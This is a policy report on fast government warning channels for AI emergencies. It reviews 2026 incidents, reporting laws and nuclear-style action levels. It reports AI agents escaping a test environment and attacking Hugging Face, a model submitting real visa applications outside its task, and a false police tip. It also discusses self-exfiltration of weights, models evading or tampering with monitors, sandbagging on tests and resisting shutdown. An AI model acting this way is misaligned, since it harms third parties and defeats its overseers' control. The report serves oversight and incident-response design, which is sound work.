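The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public much sooner. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23, about three weeks later at most. However, monitoring an incident already in the news doesn't require a warning channel.

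One likely reason for the difference is the number of agents involved. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An attack by hundreds of agents on a well-known technology company is hard to overlook, whereas the Medicare breach was carried out by one agent among billions of runs.

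OpenAI also notified the European Union, which has rules on AI incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office judged this disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has rules too. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

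### Applications for visas and a false tip

Anthropic's cases took even longer to surface. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

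Anthropic discovered this in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. By then, at least 130 days had passed since the May application, and Anthropic had known about the problem for no more than about 17 of them. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic also discovered that tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

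Once Anthropic knew about its incident, it took days, or at most two and a half weeks, to report it, compared with OpenAI's 29 days for the Medicare breach. But at both companies, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. The State Department had 20 strange applications on file for weeks or months, and apparently nobody there connected them with an AI model.

Searching old records can't produce fast warnings. If a team reviews all its runs every 30 days and incidents happen at random times, an incident waits 15 days on average before the next review starts. To cut that average to ten minutes, the team would have to start a review every 20 minutes, which amounts to continuous monitoring.

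These cases may also make escalation look slower than it usually is. A retrospective search finds the incidents that live monitoring missed, so its results will include long delays. Companies may have caught and stopped other incidents within minutes without publishing them. But the list also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, and their escalation time is still growing.

### "This notification and remediation process is not optional"

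The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure with what officials called a mandate. The mandate came from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up at the end of September. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), published by Axios on October 9, includes the full text. Its central sentence is that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then quickly repair any harm.

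The mandate is a statement to the press that cites no statute and sets no penalty. Its closest thing to a legal basis is what it calls a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the accord that Trump signed with their chief executives. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the accord's launch on September 29 to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord isn't binding, although Trump called it "morally binding." Seven weeks after the mandate, Fischer and Presta wrote that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents.

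A company might obey anyway, because the government is a large customer and the task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which threatened AI companies with legal action days after the accord. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the announcement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The mandate lacks most of what a reporting channel needs. It covers all AI companies and all "incidents", a word it doesn't define. The deadline is "immediately", but the mandate doesn't say whether that means immediately after the event or after its discovery. Companies must be transparent with "the entities involved and the public" and cooperate with law enforcement, but the mandate names no office that must receive reports and gives no telephone number. CRITIC's 1958 rules specified all of these details except a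 telephone number, which its network made unnecessary.

Under the statement, the company must tell someone at once if a model is escaping. But it doesn't specify whom an engineer who sees this at 3 a.m. should call, or whether anyone in Washington would be on duty to answer.

The administration has filled some of these gaps since then:

- **October 15.** The task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The window closes on February 12, 2027.
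- **October 16.** Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing.
- **November 12.** Task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, based this on an unnamed official, because the meeting was private.

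Michael's system was still in development in mid-November, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays Reuters, reports that officials at the same November meeting also looked for ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. It also notes that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring.

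The change in November makes sense because a limit on liability makes reporting less risky for a company. In October the task force had threatened companies that reported late, which also gave a company that was already late a reason to say nothing. But the limit is advice to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff would look for. A company's lawyers could easily hold back the first message while they remove such details, much as NSA's reviewers softened the *Pueblo* advisory.

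*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most useful of the three steps for anyone designing a channel. (NIST is the federal standards institute and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency.) The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require harm to outsiders. All four cases above would probably qualify, as would the model that copies its own weights. The guidance also defines near-misses and calls for developers to run drills that include reporting and to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them.

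If a foreign spy steals a model's weights, the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident and not a control incident, because no AI agent has acted without instructions. A warning channel built around the new definition alone would therefore not cover theft, one of the two dangers that most need a fast warning.

The guidance lists "Notify Government" as the ninth of its ten voluntary practices. In May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, had distinguished the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which it defined as formally notifying a designated government body. By early December, the administration did not appear to have publicly designated a single body to receive urgent reports from every AI company.

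### Deadlines in law

Several laws do set deadlines, most of them in days.

| Rule | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
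| EU, code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| China, general cybersecurity incidents | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | Since November 2025 |

California's 24-hour deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines narrowly. Theft or escape of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The engineer's escaping model might therefore qualify if it hid what it was doing. If it copied itself openly, the company would not have to report the escape until somebody was hurt.

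The New York and Illinois laws shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. A rule like the U.S. Marine Corps', which applies to any event that could reach the threshold, might have covered some of these breakouts.

The EU's definition has a similar gap. A "serious incident" under the AI Act involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said serious cybersecurity breaches count as well, but its guidance isn't binding. So it is unclear whether OpenAI had to send the report that the AI Office then found insufficient.

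The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day category explicitly includes a model that exfiltrates its own weights. The code is therefore one of the few documents that both name the engineer's emergency and set a deadline for reporting it, but five days is 720 times as long as CRITIC's ten minutes.

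China's nearest equivalent is a general rule for cybersecurity incidents and doesn't deal specifically with AI. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, central government bodies two hours, and most other network operators four. The thresholds mostly concern outages, leaked data and financial losses, so a model that escaped without causing any of these might not count. The rule also sets deadlines for the offices that receive the reports, which is a feature worth copying. In the most serious infrastructure cases, these offices have half an hour to pass the report to national authorities. Services Australia had no comparable deadline when it received OpenAI's email.

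If each deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had sent its notice as late as allowed after August 12, the 54 days before discovery and the nine days in Canberra would have stayed the same.

| Deadline after discovery | Breach to Prime Minister's office |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 92 days |
| 15 days | 78 days |
| 5 days | 68 days |
| 72 hours | 66 days |
| 24 hours | 64 days |
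| Immediately | 63 days |

Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours saves two weeks, and changing it to "immediately" saves one more day. These deadlines all run from discovery, so none of them shortens the 54 days before it. A deadline that ran from the event would cover those days, but it would also require reports of things that nobody had noticed. It would be more practical to require developers to monitor their agents while they run and to keep the logs, so that there is evidence to find.

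Slow reporting laws can still be useful because their main purpose is to let regulators and other companies learn from failures. A careful report after two weeks is often better for that than a guess after ten minutes. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where all four of the cases above occurred. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early. These changes would give governments much better information, but none of them would alert officials immediately in an emergency.

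Most countries have even less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed public information about 24 countries available by the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

### What companies promise

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Several 2025 versions mention governments, with varying firmness, and later versions may differ.

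xAI's was the closest to a promise of an urgent warning. If the company learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control, it would immediately notify the relevant law enforcement agencies. Anthropic's said that it would notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its basic safety standard. Google DeepMind's was the softest. If a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities.

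The Anthropic and Google DeepMind commitments concern what a model can do, which a company usually learns from planned tests. They might not have covered the visa applications, since filling in a form requires no dangerous capability. Only xAI's commitment deals with an emergency in progress, and it lets the company judge which agencies could help. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time.

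The companies' conduct is better evidence than their promises. Fischer and Presta describe another case, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic at least went to the affected governments themselves. After a year of bad publicity, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have stronger reasons to report quickly, and their next few incidents will show whether they do.

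### Rules for a government's own project

Most of these rules would not apply to a project that the US government ran itself. The White House mandate addresses companies. States generally can't regulate the federal government, so SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would apply at most to a contractor, and a contractor doing federal work might argue that it was exempt too. The voluntary guidance is for any organization that trains or tests highly capable agents, which would include a national laboratory, but the laboratory could ignore it.

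Older cybersecurity rules fill part of the gap and set much shorter deadlines. Under US law, a cybersecurity incident at a federal agency includes a violation of the agency's own security policies. A model that copied itself to an outside machine would almost certainly violate one of those policies. Under federal guidelines from 2017, a civilian agency has one hour to notify CISA after its security center identifies an incident. Classified national security systems follow separate rules. Companies that handle sensitive defense information under Pentagon contracts have 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident.

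The Department of Energy matters most here because of the Genesis Mission. It has two relevant orders, which also bind the contractors that run most of its laboratories. The details below come from the versions issued in 2016 and 2017, and current limits may differ.

- **Order 232.2A, on occurrence reporting.** Staff have two hours after discovering an abnormal event to decide which category it belongs to. The categories mostly concern injuries, radiation, contamination and nuclear safety. An AI incident would probably have to go under a catch-all heading for matters that concern management.
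- **Order 151.1D, on emergency management.** A site must notify headquarters and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring one of the more serious emergencies, and within 30 minutes for the rest. The order was written with fires, chemical releases and attacks on nuclear sites in mind.

The 15 minutes start only when somebody declares an emergency, which the engineer couldn't do. A designated manager would first have to agree that a runaway model was an emergency under an order that doesn't mention runaway models.

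Military projects have the OPREP-3 reporting system, and a commander could use it to report an escaping AI model as a BEELINE or a PINNACLE. But none of the flagwords in the Air Force's published rules is specific to AI, and the CRITIC directive's examples don't mention AI either.

A government project would therefore start better prepared than OpenAI was in August, with staffed watch centers, short deadlines, and people who practice using them. A private developer in California is in nearly the opposite position, because it is covered by a law written specifically for AI but has up to 15 days to file most reports. In neither case does a rule require an engineer to treat a model copying its own weights as an emergency and report it within minutes.

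## Which AI danger signals should trigger an urgent warning

A rule requiring engineers to report AI emergencies within minutes must define what counts as an emergency. If the definition is too broad, the watch center will receive warnings that could have waited until morning. If it is vague, the engineer at 3 a.m. will have to work out whether an odd log entry qualifies, and in the invented example recognizing the danger already took 25 minutes.

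### Minutes, days or weeks

One way to sort the signals is by how soon serious harm could follow if nobody acted.

| Signal | Time before serious harm | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights are leaving the project | Minutes | Urgent channel |
| An agent is working on outside systems without permission | Minutes | Urgent channel |
| Operators can't confirm that they can stop a model | Minutes | Urgent channel |
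| A test reveals a dangerous capability | Hours or days | Call to the responsible manager the same day |
| Staff find a backdoor in a model that few people use | Hours or days | Call to the responsible manager the same day |
| A model deceives its testers slightly more often each month | Weeks | Periodic report |

Other proposals sort signals by subject. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a US clearinghouse for reports about the AI systems that labs use internally. It would sort reports into four categories: dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. These categories would help the clearinghouse find the right experts, but they don't indicate how fast to move. For example, security breaches would include both an insider copying a model's weights tonight and a hack of a supplier last year.

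The time available also depends on the project's equipment. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the first sign appears when copying starts. In the faster version of the engineer scenario, the official understands the warning after 95 minutes.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy the weights | When the official understands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 82 minutes too late |
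| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 38 minutes before the end |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours 13 minutes | More than 20 hours before the end |

At the highest speed, the thief finishes before the engineer recognizes the danger, so only an automatic block could stop the theft. The warning would still help officials look for the thief and the copy. At the lowest speed, even the original four-hour channel would be fast enough. Capping outgoing traffic could therefore gain the project more time than any improvement to the channel.

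A dangerous capability found in testing usually leaves more time to respond. If a model on an isolated machine gives expert help with biological weapons, nobody outside the test team can use that help yet. But if thousands of people already have access to the model, the same result should be reported through the urgent channel, because one of them may be asking the same questions.

Under Mehta's proposal, averages over weeks to a few quarters would set a model's basic safeguards, and a test result that crossed a preset threshold would tighten them at once.

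### Criteria for international incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) covers when a country should involve other countries in an AI incident. An engineer deciding whether to wake an official faces a different decision, but both decisions need triggers that work before anyone has all the facts.

The researchers reviewed California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and code of practice, and incident rules from fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance. From these they chose eight criteria, which they arranged as a flowchart:

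1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the system within the framework's scope?
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has harm in any category reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Is harm spreading across borders, or does containing it require action abroad?
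7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Has a near miss exposed a weakness that other AI systems may share?

Assessors generally escalate an incident if the answer to the third, fifth, sixth or seventh question is yes. A yes to the eighth leads to an alert, which is a request for help or a notice to others. Assessors discard an incident that meets none of these conditions. For the fourth question, "recent" means within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of root cause.

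Three conditions call for immediate escalation through an urgent channel: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model have left the developer and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer can't confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down. None requires proof of harm. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

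Gomez and colleagues justify escalating without proof when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. Under this wording, doubt is also a reason to escalate, so an engineer who can't prove that a model is out of control need only show that nobody can confirm it is under control.

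The weight-theft condition applies only to models that would make misuse significantly easier, which is hard to judge. Nobody should have to make that judgment during a theft, so the project could make it for each model before training starts and display the answer on the engineer's console.

### How the criteria performed

The researchers tested the flowchart on ten incidents and on invented variations of them.

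| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted for AI models to learn |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | A ricin plot in India with unknown AI involvement; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a shooting in Canada |

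The flowchart worked best on discrete, severe events with a clear link to AI. But none of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, and only one, the agent that defamed the maintainer, was listed under loss of control. The test therefore provides little evidence about these two triggers, which are among those an urgent channel would need most. The researchers also worked from documented cases and had no deadline.

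Even so, they applied their own criteria inconsistently. In one passage they attribute the escalation of the deepfake case to the combined severity of the images, but in another they write that the case never reached the required severity and escalated because the harm crossed borders. An engineer with five minutes to decide would do worse, which is a reason to give engineers a short list of conditions and leave the flowchart to people with more time.

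The second criterion is also unclear, which matters for government projects. The framework is supposed to cover every field of use, yet the test excluded the Israeli targeting systems because they were military. Gomez and colleagues estimate that this case would otherwise have had the highest severity of the ten, and suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere. A military AI project would need that referral route from the start, or the second criterion could exclude its most serious incidents.

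Slow harms caused a different problem. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no clear beginning and always crosses borders when a product is used worldwide, so following the flowchart would mean escalating it indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring a normal rate and escalating only when the rate rises abnormally, as banks already do with fraud losses.

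### The case against a minute-scale channel

A skeptic could argue from the same ten incidents that most AI danger is too slow or too ambiguous for an urgent channel. A warning within minutes might have made a large difference in perhaps two of them: the state-sponsored hacking, and the exposed database, which researchers entered in less than three minutes. Investigators connected the parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened. It is still unclear whether AI played any part in the ricin case, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology.

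This argument is right about most AI harms, but the sample can't show how common fast dangers are, because the researchers chose the incidents for variety. At least one of the fast signals in the table has already occurred: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An emergency channel can be worth having even if staff rarely use it, especially if it relies on watch officers already on duty.

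The skeptic's argument does support keeping the list of urgent triggers short. An alert about a monthly trend would take up the same officers' attention as an alert about stolen model weights, and nobody could do much about the trend before morning. Three or four triggers for dangers that need a response within minutes are probably enough for one project, with ordinary phone calls and periodic reports for everything else.

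### Action levels at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants set their emergency triggers in advance. Each trigger, called an emergency action level, is a specific event or symptom that indicates an emergency is under way. Once the plant reaches one, its emergency plan specifies the response, according to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*. Each level belongs to one of four classes, from least to most serious: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency.

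The federal regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50* as of August 2026, requires plants to base action levels on instrument readings and plant conditions, such as the pressure inside the containment building. The levels must also cover armed attacks. The plant's operator agrees on them with state and local governments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them, and the operator reviews them with those governments every year. The governments have therefore already agreed which readings mean an emergency before the operator calls to report one.

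The time limits come from the regulation and an NRC summary.

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Operators assess the condition and declare an emergency | 15 minutes after the signs become available to them |
| The plant notifies state and local governments | 15 minutes after the declaration |
| The plant notifies the NRC | As soon as possible, at most 1 hour after the declaration |

State and local officials should therefore know within 30 minutes of the first readings, but the NRC may not know for 75 minutes. The plant calls the state and county first because they can order people to take shelter or leave. An AI project could likewise call whoever can cut off the model's network access before anyone who only needs to be informed.

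The first clock starts when the readings become available to the operators, even if nobody has looked at them. This avoids the weaknesses of both the incident clock and the awareness clock, and would suit any AI signal that an instrument can display. Signs that only a person can recognize would still need an awareness clock.

The 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency became a requirement in 2011. The NRC had used it as a guideline since 1995, but between 2000 and 2009 it found 13 real events in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all. All 13 belonged to the two least serious classes. Over the same period, plants reported good results in drills. Federal Register (2011) doesn't give the total number of real emergencies, so the failure rate is unknown.

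The nuclear drills may have been too easy. In almost every major exercise, the emergency rose through the emergency classes in order and radiation escaped only after operators had declared a general emergency, so staff could guess what came next. An AI project that always rehearses the same escape scenario would have the same problem, so some of its exercises should begin with an ambiguous reading or turn out to be false alarms.

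The regulation requires a plant to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes. Operators may delay the declaration if they urgently need to protect the public in some other way and the delay doesn't stop the authorities from doing their part. They may not use the 15 minutes to try to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. Under the same rule, the engineer could disconnect the model before making the call, but couldn't spend 15 minutes trying to fix the problem quietly.

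These rules may change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed making performance-based emergency planning, which relies more on demonstrated results than on fixed requirements, available to all reactor types. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the executive order on faster licensing. It is unclear whether the 15-minute limits would remain under the proposal.

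An AI project could write its own action levels in the same style. "The model is behaving suspiciously" would be a poor action level because two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether it had been met. "More than 50 gigabytes of weight files have gone to an address outside the project" is much better. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second would reach that level after 40 seconds. "The model is still running 30 seconds after a shutdown command" would also work.

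The comparison is limited because engineers understand how pressure in a reactor relates to danger, but nobody has a comparable gauge for a model's intentions. Action levels for AI will therefore work best for things that a project can count, such as bytes, connections and failed commands. A project that trains several new models a year should also review the levels before each one starts training, because an annual review would be too slow.

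### Would an AI warning already qualify?

The CRITIC directive defines critical information broadly, but ODNI adds that this includes acts by "foreign governments, organizations, or individuals" that could imminently jeopardize vital US interests. Two hypothetical cases show how much it matters who is behind an event and who notices it.

In one case, an NSA analyst reads intercepted messages in which a foreign intelligence service discusses the model weights it is currently copying from a US government project. The analyst should send a CRITIC, even without confirmation, because a foreign government is acting, the harm is imminent, and the analyst works for an intelligence agency. The copying also fits the directive's example of malicious cyber activity.

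In the other case, the engineer works for a contractor at a Department of Energy laboratory and sees the model copy itself to a rented server in Ohio. As written, the rules don't cover this warning, because no foreigner is involved and the engineer isn't an intelligence official. The word "includes" arguably leaves room for domestic threats, but the directive also describes the messages in its communications network as "critical foreign intelligence", which favors a reading that excludes them.

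OPREP-3 has no such requirement for foreign involvement. What matters is whether the event concerns a military unit and how serious it is.

| Event | CRITIC | OPREP-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign spies copy the weights; an NSA analyst notices | Fits | Fits only if a military unit runs the project |
| A model copies itself at an energy laboratory; a contractor notices | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| A model copies itself at an Air Force unit | Doesn't fit | Fits if the commander considers it serious enough |

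The Department of the Air Force's restricted reporting matrix may already have an entry for AI. If it doesn't, the commander would have to decide by analogy.

The AI project should use one trigger for model weights leaving without permission, whoever or whatever is moving them. A theft and an escape could look the same at first, with large files going to an unknown address, and investigators may need days to find out whether a spy, an employee or the model itself was responsible. If the trigger depended on who was responsible, the engineer would have to wait for the fact that is hardest to establish before sending a warning. The people who receive the warning should decide which legal category applies.

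### People and automatic alarms

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI monitoring still misses too much to be the only source of warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of this year's incidents by searching old records weeks or months later. According to Gomez and colleagues, three of the four linked incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents, which a project could not have done from its own logs alone.

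Tests for dangerous capabilities can also miss them. Mehta cites 2024 research in which advanced models deliberately did worse on tests they recognized. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but one that does find them still warrants a phone call.

Sometimes monitoring detects a danger but nobody passes the warning on. Before the shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account because of violent activity, but it didn't alert the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. That decision might have been different with a lower threshold, but not with better detection.

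These cases show what monitoring missed, but not how often it raises false alarms. Even a very accurate monitor could raise many. If a project's agents complete 10 million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a million, it will raise ten false alarms a day. A duty engineer could check ten alarms, but a senior official who got ten calls a day would soon stop answering.

An alarm should send a warning automatically when an instrument can measure the danger sign and the harm could happen before a person decides what to do. Weight files crossing the 50-gigabyte level and a failed shutdown command both qualify. The alarm should go to the duty engineer and the watch center at the same time, so the warning doesn't depend on one person being awake or willing to report it. Automation removes the time a person needs to notice the sign and decide to send a warning, which was 30 minutes in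 the invented example. A watch officer should still check the alarm, under a strict time limit, before waking the senior official.

A person should send the warning when a danger sign needs interpretation. An engineer might read a model's notes and realize it is planning to avoid a shutdown, or notice that two log entries that look harmless separately are worrying together. A byte counter would not detect either sign. The engineer must be free to send a warning even if every monitor shows normal readings, because the monitors may have missed the danger or the model may have tampered with them. For the same reason, a monitor that unexpectedly stops reporting should trigger an alarm.

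## A warning channel for an AI project, minute by minute

Several published proposals cover parts of an urgent warning channel for AI, but none sets a time limit for each step between the engineer who sees a danger and the official who acts on it. Hastings-Woodhouse designs a channel for a single government project, and Mehta designs one between AI companies and the government. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how to respond once an AI is out of control.

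| Proposal | Speed | Who gets the warning | Who may act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | No deadline for the warning; a written justification within an hour of a pause | The President and several project teams at once | Any technical employee can pause training; the board has the final say on resuming | A message format and a time limit for acknowledgment |
| Mehta | No deadline in minutes | A government clearinghouse, then expert groups, then the National Security Council in extreme cases | Expert groups, following plans agreed in advance | A legal duty to report |
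| Gruetzemacher | Some steps are automatic | Not covered | More senior officials for costlier steps | Detecting and verifying the danger |

Two other works identify the gap but don't fill it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) calls for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect but doesn't include one.

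### What the proposals add

Besides the periodic reports described earlier, Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance. Company frameworks offer a range of intervals for the reports that follow each set increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). When the plan appeared, OpenAI's framework called for new tests after each doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. The project would set its reporting thresholds well below the level that would require it to stop development, so leaders would hear about a capability while they still had time to decide what to do. For emergency drills, Hastings-Woodhouse points to the State Department's CRITIC exercises, which aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

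Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, take in the reports, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, evaluate them. The clearinghouse would rank reports partly by a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of outside systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. If C is 100 and A is 0.8, an isolated model with a reach of 0.01 scores 0.8, and the same model with a reach of 0.5 scores 40.

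The clearinghouse would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, and would assume some minimum reach for the most capable models. That works for a planned release, but in an escape the reach changes within minutes, so the engineer's warning could arrive while the model still had its old, low score. An urgent channel should rank a warning by the reach the model would have if the warning were true.

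Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI deliberately works against its operators. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, and operators can reset them quickly. Against a hostile AI, officials authorize each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An engineer at 3 a.m. usually can't tell which kind of case it is, but the first step, isolating the system, is much the same in both. The distinction matters more when somebody wants to reconnect the system, and it is safer to assume the AI is hostile until there is evidence that it isn't.

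The "self-exfiltration window" described in the same framework is a good reason to work in minutes. This is the short period when a model has escaped but hasn't yet set up spare copies or a distributed presence, and still depends on computers and networks that people can identify and shut off.

### An illustrative channel

The design below is an untested illustration. It assumes a government project whose computers have some connection to outside networks. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project isolate its training data centers from those networks entirely. That would prevent the incident described later but make it harder to share a system among laboratories.

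The channel has two levels. RED means that serious harm could occur before morning, and AMBER means that the responsible manager must hear about the problem the same day. An engineer deciding whether to call only needs to know whether the problem can wait. Finer scales are useful to an agency comparing incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity. The scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, goes up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work.

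The duty engineer and the network security analyst on shift must each send a RED warning for any of the urgent signals identified earlier: escaping weights, unauthorized work on outside systems or a failed shutdown. Naming two people on each shift makes it clear who has to send the warning. Everyone else on the technical staff, including contractors, may send one about anything that worries them as much.

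Researchers might reasonably object to learning military reporting formats. Hastings-Woodhouse answers with examples from civilian work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and airlines have trained junior crew members to speak up since a series of fatal accidents in the 1970s. Many construction and manufacturing firms let employees refuse dangerous work, though this protects a worker's own refusal and doesn't stop the whole site. None of these systems requires the person raising the alarm to know much procedure. In the illustrative channel, the engineer has to remember only one word and one telephone, and the watch officers learn the rest as part of their job.

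The message has five lines:

1. Flagword and the time of the first sign.
2. The sender's post and a fixed telephone number.
3. What the sender sees.
4. What the sender has done, and what is still happening.
5. The sender's best guess, marked as a guess, and the decision needed.

The engineer's direct phone rings four addressees at once.

| Addressee | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
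| Project watch center | 1 minute | The engineer calls a government watch center at another site by ordinary landline |
| Pause contact | 2 minutes | The watch officer calls the deputy |
| Duty official | 3 minutes | The watch officer calls the first of two substitutes, then the second |
| Project director | None | The others carry on |

The pause contact comes from Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. Senior staff take turns in the role, and whoever holds it is the only intermediary needed to stop a training run. This removes a chain of approvals but makes one person indispensable, since even the President's order to stop would go through the contact. Appointing a deputy with equal authority is an easy fix.

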